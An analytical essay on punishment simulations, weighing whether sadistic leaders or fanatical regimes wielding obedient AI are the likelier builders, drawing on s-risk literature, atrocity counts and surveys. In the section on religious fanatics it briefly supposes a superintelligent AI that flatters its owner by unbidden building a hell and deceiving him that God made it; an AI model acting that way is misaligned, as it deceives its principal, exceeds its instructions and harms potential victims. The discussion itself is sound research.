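# Vengeful Regimes and Malevolent Leaders as Builders of Punishment Simulations

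## Punishment simulations and the people suspected of wanting them

A punishment simulation is a computer process built to make a conscious simulated mind suffer as a penalty, whether out of revenge or for someone's satisfaction. Nobody has built one or knows whether anyone could. Some writers on the long-term future still take the possibility seriously because they think advanced AI might remove most practical limits on what a ruler can do to people he hates. They disagree about which rulers, if any, would want one.

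*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on political and religious extremism, includes a hypothetical case set in 2040. The leader of a theocratic state, who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands, obtains a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) that serves his preferences. The question is what the AI would let him do to his opponents that he could not do before.

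A vengeful ruler already has prisons and interrogators, but his prisoners age and die, and they need cells and guards, who sometimes refuse orders. Opponents who flee abroad or die before the police arrive escape punishment. If simulated minds are possible at all, a regime could keep a simulated prisoner running for as long as it had hardware and electricity, could run the same one many times, and might try to copy somebody it never caught. The prisons are documented, but the claims about simulated prisoners are inferences about technology that does not exist.

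### What would count, and what would not

An ordinary prison, however cruel, does not meet the definition, because it holds living people whose sentences end with release or death. A virtual-reality penalty for a living person does not meet it either. A court could in principle use a headset to make an afternoon feel very long to a convict, but he would still have a single brain and a human lifespan, and the state could not duplicate him.

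Some punishment simulations might contain no one who can suffer. People already torment characters in video games. A reader replying to *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka's 2026 essay on what a dictator would want after long reflection, imagined a person who locks up a dozen characters from The Sims, a household-simulation game, because it is funny. This hurts no one. A dictator could likewise order the torment of an enemy and watch a convincing likeness beg for mercy, without knowing that it feels nothing. He would be satisfied, and there would be no victim. An observer might be unable to distinguish this simulation from one in which the likeness does suffer.

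The definition also depends on purpose. A civilisation that ran detailed simulations of evolution for research might create billions of suffering minds, and that could be a catastrophe, but the suffering would not be intended as punishment.

### Digital minds and two things nobody knows

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers. It could be an AI that engineers built from scratch and that turned out to have feelings, or a copy of a human being. Making such a copy is usually called whole brain emulation, which means reproducing a particular brain in enough detail that the software behaves as that person would. An emulation of a jailed journalist would remember her childhood, recognise her editor's voice and lose her temper at the same things that she does.

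Nobody knows whether any of this software could suffer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* says that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, depending on how they are built, but calls this position philosophically controversial. A faithful emulation of someone in pain would also be in pain if feeling depends only on what a system computes, but would feel nothing if feeling requires living tissue. Asking the emulation would not help much, because software that behaves exactly like the journalist will report pain as she would, whichever theory is true.

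It is also unknown whether anyone could copy a particular person. No laboratory has emulated a human brain. A vengeful ruler might most want to punish enemies who have died or escaped, and their brains may not be available to scan. His technicians could perhaps use letters, recordings and other people's memories to make something that resembles such a person. Philosophers disagree about whether even a perfect copy would be the same person or a new one with the same memories, and an enemy living in exile would not feel his copy's suffering.

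The two uncertainties come apart. A simulated mind might suffer without resembling anybody in particular, and a flawless behavioural copy might feel nothing. For there to be a victim, only the capacity to suffer matters. To reach a chosen enemy, the regime would need a faithful copy as well, and perhaps also a particular answer to the question of identity. (A ruler in a rage may not care about the answer.)

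### Where the fear sits among suffering risks

Most of the writing on this subject belongs to the study of suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. One example is a future in which vast numbers of conscious programs live in misery. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) limit the term to risks of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. By that standard, tormenting one simulated dissident for a thousand years would be an atrocity but not an s-risk.

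The number of victims could be very large, though. Sotala and Gloor cite a published estimate that a single star might support 10^25 minds. If a regime condemned one mind in a million, it would hold 10^19 prisoners, more than a billion times the number of people now alive. They have a separate category, an "astronomical suffering outcome", for futures in which only a fraction of the population lives in hellish conditions but that fraction's suffering outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. So a future could be pleasant for nearly everyone and still contain suffering on this scale. The estimate is not a forecast, and it assumes that minds can run on computers, which is the open question discussed above.

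The Center on Long-Term Risk divides s-risks by how the suffering comes about:

- *Agential*, or deliberate: an intelligent being with great resources intends the harm, as when a vindictive ruler gains control of powerful technology.
- *Incidental*: the harm is a side effect of some other large project, as in the evolution simulations above. Factory farming is the nearest existing analogy, since farmers want meat and have no interest in the animals' pain.
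- *Natural*: no agent brings the harm about, as with wild animals that starve or fall sick.

Punishment simulations are deliberate by definition, so the intentions of whoever is in charge are central in a way that they are not for factory farming. How likely such simulations are is a separate question, and the Center itself thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than, for example, human extinction.

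### Why an obedient AI turns attention to its owner

Early discussion of superintelligent AI focused on machines with the wrong goals. Sotala and Gloor describe the standard worst case as an AI that was indifferent to human survival and killed everyone as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Much technical work since then has tried to get AI to do what people ask.

If that work succeeds, the result is intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what the person directing it wants. It would help a secret police force find dissidents in hiding just as it would help a mountain rescue team find missing hikers. The danger then lies in what its owner wants. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk holds that aligning AI with human intent is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks.

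Obedience also matters because dictators have always depended on other people, who are unreliable. Officers plot, clerks leak lists, and jailers take pity on prisoners. An AI that did all their work would not need persuading. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) imagines Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI and the ability to avoid death by uploading his mind, and points out that nobody would be left to restrain him. The scenario is an example of lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced.

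Engineers could aim for something other than plain obedience. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* distinguishes an AI that does what its user wants now from one that does what the user *would* want after learning more, thinking longer and becoming wiser. Those improved wishes are called extrapolated volition. (The "CEV" in the title of Habryka's essay stands for coherent extrapolated volition, the best-known version.) A man who wants revenge on the neighbour who he thinks poisoned his dog would presumably drop the idea on learning that the dog died of old age. A main point of dispute is whether a dictator's hatreds would disappear as easily. Engineers could also have the AI follow written principles that do not depend on any one user, so that it could refuse the order, though in the 2040 case the theocrat might be the one who writes them.

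The weight to give the obedient case depends on what developers build. One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a reply to Habryka, expects that any solution to alignment will take the form of following instructions. The commenter thinks human rivalry will then probably leave someone fairly power-hungry in charge. This is a guess, but it explains why people who are fairly hopeful about the technical problem still argue about dictators.

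### Cruelty as a means and cruelty as an end

Regimes have had many reasons for hurting people, and the reasons lead to very different predictions about a ruler who has won.

Instrumental cruelty is harm done for a further end, such as deterrence, a confession or keeping power. During the Great Purge, Stalin's secret police tortured prisoners into confessing to treason they had not committed, and the regime could then use the confessions. Family punishment, which penalizes relatives for what one member did or is accused of, can also be instrumental, since someone who knows his parents will be sent to a camp may decide not to defect. Intrinsic cruelty is harm wanted for its own sake, out of pleasure, hatred or a belief that the victim deserves it. According to Albert Speer, whom Althaus and Baumann quote, Hitler had a film of the 1944 plotters dying shown over and over. If Speer's recollection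 is right, it is hard to see what further purpose private screenings could have served.

Real cases usually mix the two motives. The executions also warned other officers, and a torturer who enjoys his work may extract confessions too. The distinction still matters in this debate because instrumental cruelty ought to fade once nothing threatens the ruler, while intrinsic cruelty could continue even then. A ruler with only instrumental motives would gain nothing from tormenting a simulated enemy in secret, though he might gain something by announcing it. An insecure regime could threaten to copy a dissident's children, and the threat would be useful even if it were a bluff.

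Psychologists approach the intrinsic kind through personality. The dark tetrad is a set of four traits they study together: narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a strong need for admiration; Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and deceive for one's own ends; psychopathy, callousness and a lack of guilt; and sadism, pleasure in the pain of others. All four come in degrees. Many people enjoy seeing a political opponent embarrassed, but very few would enjoy seeing him tortured. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with some highly elevated tetrad traits, and it has the same meaning here.

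A person can also want others to suffer without enjoying it. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Someone who would want a murderer punished even on a desert island, with nobody to deter and no chance of another crime, has a retributive intuition. Most people seem to have some intuitions like this, and most of them accept limits on who deserves punishment and how much. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is concerned with people who lose those limits. It defines ideological fanaticism as the combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a readiness to use any means. The evil camp can grow to include members of the fanatics' own religion, as when Islamic State fighters killed other Muslims for insufficient piety.

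### From hostile machines to human rulers

The idea has a short history. Sotala and Gloor note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom included a "hellish" level of severity in a 2013 chart of possible catastrophes but listed no concrete outcome at that level. In 2014 he discussed "mindcrime", roughly the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer's own workings. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave s-risks their usual definition in 2016, and Sotala and Gloor's paper followed a year later. In these discussions, the suspected cause was mostly a machine or an inattentive civilisation.

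Althaus and Baumann shifted attention to what particular human beings might do with the technology. Their essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 April 2020 and was read beyond the small group that studies s-risks. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours built a problem profile around it, *Risks from malevolent actors*, and rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. A later note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, discussed fanaticism alongside malevolence. Its author hoped to write more about both, especially fanatical ideologies, and the long essay on fanaticism took up that theme. In April 2026 Habryka argued that even Vladimir Putin, given everything he wanted and time to think, would probably make a decent future. The reply about individual CEVs appeared on 6 May, and commenters on both posts debated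 sadists, zealots and hereditary kings.

Althaus and Baumann see the danger in cruel leaders, who often reach power and might use advanced technology to cause more suffering than any earlier tyrant could. The fanaticism essay adds the danger of regimes convinced of their own righteousness, which could consider endless punishment just and still think so however long they reflected. Habryka answers that rulers are cruel mostly because they have to be to keep power, so a secure ruler would have little reason to punish anyone and even less to create new people to punish.

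## The case that cruel leaders are the main danger

Althaus and Baumann argue that people with strong dark traits often reach power, that such people took part in several of the worst catastrophes in history, and that advanced technology would remove the limits on what they could do. Historians can check the first two claims, at least roughly, but the third is a forecast.

### From dark traits to catastrophe

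Much of the support for the first step is a list of leaders that includes Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot, Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania and the first two Kims of North Korea. The list is good evidence that such people can reach the top. Because it is weak evidence of how often they do, Althaus and Baumann also give reasons to expect them to gain power. Narcissists and Machiavellians tend to crave power and fame, so they are more likely to seek high office. Where the rule of law has collapsed, a politician who will not betray a friend or order a killing is likely to lose to one who will.

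Neither reason applies to sadists in particular. Ruthlessness helps a politician gain power, but it is less obvious that enjoying other people's pain does. Sadists would be overrepresented among rulers mainly because the dark traits tend to occur together. Many ambitious manipulators may still take no pleasure in pain.

For the second step, Althaus and Baumann point to the Second World War, the Holocaust, Stalin's Great Terror, and Mao's Great Leap Forward and Cultural Revolution. They see a correlation between how malevolent an autocrat was and how much harm occurred under him, but they caution that journalists and historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in a leader who caused a famine than in one who ended a famine. This would produce some correlation even if personality made no difference. They add that political instability or extremist ideas might explain the atrocities better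 than the leaders' characters do.

Althaus and Baumann's best evidence that character matters is that, within the Soviet system, Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxist-Leninist ideology but did far less harm. The comparison is suggestive, but Stalin also ruled a younger and less settled state. Althaus and Baumann also think violent conditions help malevolent people rise, so a harsh period could have produced both the ruler and the harm.

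In an appendix, they concede that fascism, violent communism and fundamentalist religion have plausibly affected history much more than individual personalities have, and could pose greater long-term risks too. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, so an extra researcher might achieve more on the neglected topic. That is a sensible reason to choose a project, but it does not show that cruel leaders are the larger danger. They also argue that ideology and personality overlap, because people with dark traits are more drawn to extremist movements and a leader can reshape a doctrine to suit himself, as they think happened with Stalinism and Maoism.

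The third step covers several dangers. A malevolent person running an AI project may take more risks and ignore warning signs. He may also be more willing to make threats and carry them out, which could turn a dispute into a disaster. Althaus and Baumann come closest to discussing punishment simulations in a single sentence, where they warn that advanced technology might let sadists in power cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. They call specific scenarios "necessarily speculative", and the simulated prison is one way this could happen.

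### Why sadism matters more than the other traits

Suppose two rulers each have enough computing power to run millions of digital minds. The first is callous. He would let conscious software suffer if it ran his factories more cheaply, but he would switch to unfeeling software if that cost less. The second is a sadist who runs the minds because they suffer, so he would not switch to unfeeling software however little it cost.

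On a large enough scale, the callous ruler would cause an incidental s-risk and the sadist an agential one. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) gives sadism as its first example of an agential s-risk. Better technology could reduce incidental s-risks by making harmless alternatives cheaper, but it would make it easier for a sadist to cause the suffering he wants. Baumann hopes that sadism will be quite rare and that social pressure and the law might keep it in check, but those checks are least likely to restrain a ruler with an obedient AI.

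The other dark traits give a ruler more reason to hurt people while he is gaining power than once he has it. A Machiavellian who has beaten his rivals has little more to gain by hurting them. A narcissist wants admirers, so he would presumably rather simulate people who adore him than people to punish, though he might still want to punish those who once mocked him. Psychopathy removes the guilt that would stop most people, but it often comes with impulsiveness, which makes power harder to win and keep. *What is malevolence?*, a 2024 review of research on dark traits that Althaus co-wrote, calls this pairing "somewhat reassuring".

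The review also reports experimental evidence that sadists care whether the victim is really suffering, and that aggression alone does not satisfy them. If this holds for rulers, a sadistic dictator would have a reason to ask whether a simulated victim is conscious, while a vain or theatrical one might be content with a convincing likeness that feels nothing. The sadist might give up on simulations if his scientists told him that software cannot feel. If they told him that only some designs can, he would choose one of those.

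### Wanting to watch, and wanting more of it

Sadism, as psychologists use the term, is about enjoyment, and a ruler can enjoy only what he has time to watch. According to Speer, Hitler was content to watch one film repeatedly. A single simulated enemy could be enough to occupy a sadist, and a billion more would add nothing he could notice. So ordinary sadism might explain why a ruler would want a punishment simulation, but not why he would want an enormous one.

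An enormous punishment simulation requires somebody who wants more suffering to exist whether or not he sees it. Jim Buhler's *Understanding Sadism* (2025) defines sadism roughly this way, as an intrinsic preference for more suffering, at least in some context. A sadist in this sense need not feel pleasure. The definition excludes behaviour that only looks sadistic, such as that of a bullfighting fan who admires the skill and feels nothing for the bull. Buhler applies the same test to psychologists' questionnaires. One of them counts having humiliated people "to keep them in line" as a sign of sadism, but it could just as well be a sign of wanting order.

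The definition includes people who want suffering because they think the victim deserves it. A joyless judge who believes heretics should burn forever is a sadist in Buhler's sense, though few psychologists would call him one. This makes the concept better suited to the worst cases, but it also covers much of what other writers blame on fanaticism. So evidence that many people are sadists in this sense would not show that the danger comes from cruel personalities.

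Survey answers show the same ambiguity. *What is malevolence?* draws on a questionnaire completed by more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Of these, 16.7% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Only 11.8% of respondents disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. So at least 4.9% wanted some people to suffer without denying that hurting people would make them uncomfortable. They may have had a particular person or group in mind, which would suggest hatred or revenge more than a general taste for cruelty. Some answers were probably careless or jokes (the review allows for about 4%), which could account for most of that group. But people also tend to under-report traits they are ashamed of.

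Buhler also suggests how cruelty might have become a goal in itself. Someone who reliably punishes cheats gets cheated less, and a person who wants the cheat to suffer will punish more reliably than one who calculates the benefit each time. Evolution may therefore have made people want cheats to suffer for its own sake. He cites experiments in which players of economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again. A player who gives up a little money to punish a stranger is very different from a ruler who runs a prison for centuries, but the experiments are some evidence that people can want revenge even when it brings them no future safety.

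Spite is similar to sadism, but a spiteful person wants to frustrate what someone else wants, while a sadist wants that person to feel pain. A purely spiteful dictator could be satisfied by demolishing everything his dead rival built, since the rival's wishes would have failed. A sadistic dictator would need a copy of the rival who could suffer.

### What has to go wrong

In *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (2023), Buhler lists what would have to be true before an ill-intentioned person could bring about a lasting disaster. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The dangerous preferences, in his sense, are those that value punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. Once somebody has developed AGI, there are two broad ways for it to end up with such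 preferences:

- A person who already has them directs an AGI towards them. He may have built it himself or gained control of somebody else's, with or without authority.
- A person with milder ill will tries to direct an AGI, and the result is far worse than his own values. His extrapolated volition might be more extreme than his present wishes, the technology might fail in some strange way, or he might try to reverse the goals of a benevolent AI.

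The first path requires a person with both the preferences and the control, an AI that pursues what he wants, and, if he built it himself, no rival AI that can immediately overpower it. Each requirement makes the path less likely, though having several ways to meet a requirement raises the odds. Buhler assigns no probabilities, so readers cannot judge from the breakdown how worried to be. It is more useful for finding where a safeguard could keep a requirement from being met.

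Buhler's breakdown covers much more than punishment simulations. It would also fit a man who wanted everybody dead, and if he succeeded, nobody would be left to punish. Buhler's conditions lead to a simulated prison only if software can suffer, the person prefers his enemies' pain to their deaths, and he stays in control long enough to build it. The second path does not require a full-blown sadist. A ruler with an ordinary grudge could start a process that led to an outcome he would never have chosen.

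### How much influence sadists have

Buhler also wrote *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* in September 2024 and posted it a year later, warning that it does not necessarily reflect his current views. He starts with the factors he thinks determine the size of s-risks in general. One is how many agents there are and how well they keep their ability to control the long-term future. Another is the relative power of agents who are especially likely to cause vast suffering, such as sadists.

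He then divides the relative power of sadism into two factors. The first is how many sadistic agents exist and how sadistic they are, which depends on the ideas in circulation, on how people are born and raised, and on how developers train advanced AI. The second is whether those agents can gain decisive influence, which depends on whether they see a reason to seek it and on how well safeguards (such as screening leaders) work.

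The reference to training means that the sadist need not be human. Althaus and Baumann argue that sadism presumably evolved because it was sometimes advantageous, so competition among AIs might favor something like it again. Such an AI could try to cause suffering without a cruel leader directing it, and keeping sadists out of government would not stop it.

Buhler thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would ever create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. Because the probability starts so low, he worries that research and warnings could raise it by spreading the ideas they are meant to guard against. He calls this the saliency hazard and leaves open whether it outweighs the benefits. Working on the problem can still be worthwhile, since even a small chance of something terrible can be worth preventing, but the low estimate makes it hard to call cruel leaders the main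 danger if "main" means the most probable.

He also doubts that weakening sadists would always reduce s-risks. A sadist may also be reckless and might start a war that ends civilisation, after which nobody could build a simulation or be trapped in one. Kinder rulers might leave a larger and longer-lived civilisation, with more powerful parties who could come into conflict. All else equal, sadism is worse than its absence, but it is hard to find an intervention that changes nothing else.

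### A risk factor or a separate route

The strongest objection comes from people who share the concern. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on malevolent actors, malevolence is probably best regarded as a risk factor rather than a distinct kind of risk, because its bad influence is so broad. Smoking, similarly, raises the chance of many diseases without being one. Much of Althaus and Baumann's essay fits this description. They expect malevolent leaders to make wars, arms races, extremism, corruption and global totalitarian rule more likely, though they admit that the evidence for these links is fairly weak. On this reading, malevolent leaders make the world more dangerous in general, and the argument does not single out punishment simulations.

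The reply to this objection is that some of the scenarios do not require the world to get worse in general first. A sadist with permanent control and an obedient AI could preside over a peaceful, well-run society and still torment minds in private, and his wish to do so would be the direct cause of the suffering. The reply applies to hardly any dark trait besides sadism, because the others mostly raise the odds of something else going wrong. It also applies only if one person can get that much control and wants to use it in that way. The objection therefore seems right about malevolence in general, but there is a narrow exception, which covers nearly all of the specific worry about punishment simulations.

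If malevolence is only a risk factor, preventing wars and strengthening democratic institutions would deal with most of the problem, and many people already work on both. But if the private dungeon is a real possibility, the character of whoever controls the most powerful AI would matter even in a stable and prosperous world. 80,000 Hours is unsure how large the problem of malevolent individuals is compared with others, and knows of very little work on it.

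### What the evidence should look like if they are right

If cruel leaders are the main danger, sadism should be unusually common among powerful rulers. High scores for narcissism and Machiavellianism would not be enough, because many vain and manipulative people have no reason to torture anyone once they have won power.

If cruel leaders are the main danger, cruelty should also fall when a sadistic ruler dies and a milder one inherits the same party and doctrine, as Althaus and Baumann think happened in the Soviet Union, and rise again if another sadist takes over. If torture continues at the same rate under leaders with very different personalities, the system probably matters more than the leader's personality.

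If the argument is right, a sadistic ruler should go on hurting enemies who can no longer threaten him, sometimes in secret, and should want to see their suffering or have proof of it. Rulers who lose interest in their prisoners once the danger has passed would count against the argument, even if they had been savage earlier. For the largest scenarios, there should also be some sign that a ruler keeps wanting more victims even when he will never see most of them.

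A government of sincere believers whose leader does not enjoy cruelty should have little use for a punishment simulation. If it would build one anyway, keeping sadists out of office would not be enough to prevent it.

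## The case that regimes sure of their righteousness are the main danger

A government of sincere believers might build a punishment simulation because they thought the prisoners deserved to suffer, even if none of them enjoyed cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus and his co-authors posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 February 2026, discusses this worry at length. The post presents fanaticism as an additional danger that overlaps with that of malevolent leaders, the subject of the earlier essay Althaus co-wrote.

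### Certainty, enemies and means

Certainty here means the fanatic's belief that he has found an authority that cannot be wrong. Rudolf Hess declared that "the Führer is always right", and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan that its ruling organisation could not make mistakes. Courts allow appeals partly because most judges know they may have convicted the wrong man, but someone who cannot imagine being wrong has no reason to keep a punishment reversible.

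Dividing humanity into good and evil affects how many people a fanatic would punish, because the evil camp may include anyone who disputes part of the doctrine. Stalin had followers of Trotsky shot, although they were communists too. A fanatic who is ready to use any means also ignores limits such as pity and the law. In a 1937 toast, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the state, even if only in thought, and drank "To the complete destruction of all enemies, themselves and their kin!"

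All three marks come in degrees, and on this view the worst danger requires high levels of all of them. A Nazi who treated his beliefs as probabilities might still change his mind. Martin Luther King had radical convictions, but he remained open to evidence and opposed violence.

None of the three marks includes a wish to make people suffer, though. A fanatic could have all of them and simply want his enemies dead. Stalin toasted the destruction of his enemies, and the Nazis wanted to eliminate the Jews, but mass murder leaves nobody to hold in a simulation. The argument therefore depends on fanatics who are also retributivists. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls this combination "fanatical retributivism" and raises the concern that such people would drop the usual limits on who deserves punishment and how much.

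### Why a believer might punish more people than a sadist

A sadist who punishes for pleasure can stop when he has had enough, but a believer who thinks that a million heretics deserve punishment has not finished after the first thousand. The believer also does not need to watch the punishment. More generally, proponents of this view think moral goals use up far more resources than selfish ones. They suggest that most egoists would be happy with a galaxy or two, while a person with a moral plan for the universe also cares about galaxies he will never visit.

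Belief could also make the punishment last longer. A sadist's interest in his prisoners ends when he dies, if not earlier, but believers can train successors to continue the punishment. Many believers are also willing to die for the cause, whereas people with strong dark traits are generally self-centred. If the doctrine says that the guilty deserve to suffer forever, it gives later officials no date on which to release them.

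Fanatics might be harder to bargain with. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* gives a pessimistic view of trading with anyone who places a positive value on suffering, including sadists. Purely selfish people are easier to trade with, because they might accept a slightly less efficient technology that caused less suffering if somebody compensated them. The later essay suggests that sadists would probably be easier to bargain with than fanatics, because fanatics tend to regard compromise as betrayal.

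Officials might also compete to look devout, a process known as a purity spiral. The paper cites the French Reign of Terror and Mao's Cultural Revolution as examples. In a regime that could simulate its enemies, an official who proposed merely executing them might be accused of weakness. The competition could also widen the definition of an enemy, so that there was always someone left to punish. The paper acknowledges that this scenario is far-fetched. If it did happen, officials might vote for endless punishment out of fear of one another, even if none of them wanted it.

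But the belief that people should get what they deserve can limit punishment as well as extend it. Many retributivists think a thief deserves less than a murderer and that a prisoner who has served his sentence should go free. Some doctrines also allow for repentance. Such a believer would have a reason to release his prisoners that a sadist would lack. Whether a righteous regime would punish for longer depends on what it believes about guilt, which the three marks alone do not determine.

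### The count of atrocities

The historical argument rests on deaths from mass violence since 1800. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68%. It rates fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten, meaning at least one of the handful of most important causes. The exceptions are King Leopold's Congo, where the main motive was greed, and the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between great powers.

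They then sorted the deaths by motive and type of government, using only events with more than 500,000 deaths. These killed 253 million people:

| Group | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical actors, under any type of government | 174 million | 69% |
| Non-fanatical actors | 40 million | 16% |
| Totalitarian regimes, whatever their motive | 153 million | 60% |

The first two rows leave about 39 million deaths in neither group. The third row overlaps with them, since 138 million of the deaths caused by fanatical actors came from totalitarian regimes. This makes it hard to tell from the totals whether the beliefs or the system of government did more harm. According to the paper, the beliefs usually came first. Hitler published his racial theories in 1925, years before he took power, and Lenin was already calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906.

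The paper acknowledges that several of its choices are debatable. It splits the Second World War into three entries. It includes the famine in Soviet Ukraine, on the view that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but excludes famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million people and the Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million, on the view that nobody intended those deaths. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800. The totals for the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt, two wars in nineteenth-century China, include deaths from hunger and disease, and direct violence caused only about half the deaths.

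Adjusting for world population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and reduce the number of fanatical cases from eight to seven, but the broad finding would probably still hold. The Second World War, Mao's China, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Taiping Rebellion together account for more than 100 million deaths, and fanaticism clearly played some part in all of them.

A larger problem is that the count measures deaths, which its authors chose because they are easy to measure. They note that torture is plausibly the more relevant harm for astronomical suffering. North Korea hardly registers in the totals, with a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, yet guards in its political prison camps torture inmates, which is closer to a punishment simulation than a massacre is. The count is good evidence that fanatics are dangerous, but much weaker evidence that they want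 their enemies to stay alive and suffer.

### Famines, liberal violence and Genghis Khan

Some readers objected that counting only intentional killings favours the conclusion, because people with murderous beliefs will naturally top the list. The paper replies that the result could have been different, since people also kill on purpose for money, strategy or personal glory, as in the Congo. It adds that intentions matter more as technology improves, because a sufficiently advanced civilisation could prevent accidental famines, but its rulers' intentions would still shape what happened. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out famines, but it does not address the difference between killing people and keeping them in pain.

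Another objection concerned violence by liberal states. In Indonesia, between 500,000 and a million people died in the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence. Althaus and his co-authors accept that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but they blame a fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles. A critic answered that communists make the same excuse for Stalin. Althaus and his co-authors think the cases differ because American officials had to hide what they were doing from Congress and the public, whereas suppressing class enemies was a central part of Marxism-Leninism. Another reader warned against complacency about liberals' capacity for error, and Althaus agreed.

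If every liberal massacre counts as a lapse into fanaticism, the claim that fanatics cause most atrocities becomes hard to disprove. The paper's answer also makes the list of possible builders longer. The paper identifies only three authoritarian states as clearly fanatical today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, with about 0.5% of world output between them), but a security service inside a democracy could apparently become fanatical about one enemy.

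The Mongols are harder to fit to this argument. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that Genghis Khan killed on an enormous scale because he wanted an empire, without considering his enemies evil. The same commenter thought that Western colonisers won because they were much stronger than the people they attacked, and would have fought for material reasons even without an ideology. On this view, the main danger is an imbalance of power, and ideology has little effect on whether the stronger side harms people. The authors pointed to scholars who think Genghis believed he had a divine mandate. The commenter found this weak, since the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions.

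The authors also doubted that unequal power leads to war. They noted that wars between states were relatively rare from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any rival, and said that the values of the powerful matter most. The commenter answered that values can change, so it is safer to spread power out.

A pure conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. Genghis Khan with an obedient AI might take everybody's land, but he would gain nothing by simulating the former owners in pain, whereas a fanatic might think it was his duty to do so. The paper's explanation is therefore better than the commenter's for punishment simulations, though the commenter may well be right about why empires kill so many people. Spreading power out would help against both conquerors and fanatics.

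### Building the hell that scripture describes

Those who make this case consider religious fanatics the more worrying builders overall. They fear that a fanatic could misread Christian or Islamic texts, or use them to excuse a wish to hurt people. They do not claim that either religion tells anyone to build a hell. They know of no serious theologian who has advocated it, and they expect most would call it blasphemous, because both religions reserve that judgment for God.

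A regime sure of its righteousness could misread several religious texts. Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed would see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice in their punishment. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* also quotes Jonathan Edwards: "The sight of hell torments will exalt the happiness of the saints forever." In a verse of the Quran, God renews the burnt skin of the damned so that they keep feeling the punishment, and in some hadiths (reports of what Muhammad said) the damned far outnumber the saved. Many believers reject simple readings of such passages. Some Christians expect God to redeem everyone in the end or to let the damned cease to exist, and Sufi Muslims emphasise divine mercy.

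Someone who believes these texts could build a simulation to make scripture come true. People have acted on prophecies before. Islamic State wasted resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because it expected its final battle there. A fanatic with advanced AI might decide that faith required him to build both the paradise and the hell he had read about.

An AI might even build a punishment simulation without being ordered to. In one imagined scenario, a superintelligent system flatters its owner by changing the world to match his beliefs. It builds the paradise he expects and also a hell, because according to his scriptures the saved can see the damned. It might tell him that God made both. The owner need not be cruel, or even know that the paradise and hell were built. But a system whose only goal was to satisfy his expectations could show him convincing figures that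 felt nothing, so this version might have no victims.

The religious route has a further difficulty. A believer who is certain that God punishes sinners has no reason to do it for him. The person most likely to build a hell is someone who wants sinners to suffer forever but suspects that God has not arranged it, and the fanatics in this argument are supposed to be free of doubt. People can be certain of God's power and still act on his behalf. Those who act to fulfil a prophecy, for example, presumably believe that God could fulfil it without them. Still, this route seems to require an unusual state of mind.

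### Traitors and counterrevolutionaries

A secular fanatic does not expect an afterlife to punish anyone, so if he thinks a traitor deserves endless suffering, people would have to inflict it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes hypothetical future regimes that build simulated prisons for "traitors" or "counterrevolutionaries", and notes that officially secular governments have run systems of torture.

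The wish to inflict hellish punishment does not depend on religion. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy of making Hitler suffer as if in hell. He is adamant that he would never act on it, but someone with the same fantasy, more enemies and no such scruples might.

Secular fanatics usually lack a doctrine of eternal punishment. Communists expected class enemies to disappear once communism arrived, and a victorious regime might be content to forget them. Secular fanaticism requires fewer strange beliefs about God, but it also gives the builder less reason to make the punishment last forever. The paper's emphasis on religion therefore makes more sense for the length of the punishment than for the decision to build a simulation.

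### Who says they would create a hell

A survey of 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia tested whether anyone holds such views. The analysis included only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks and met other conditions, such as reporting that they had answered honestly. One question was whether they agreed that "If hell didn’t exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it" in order to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

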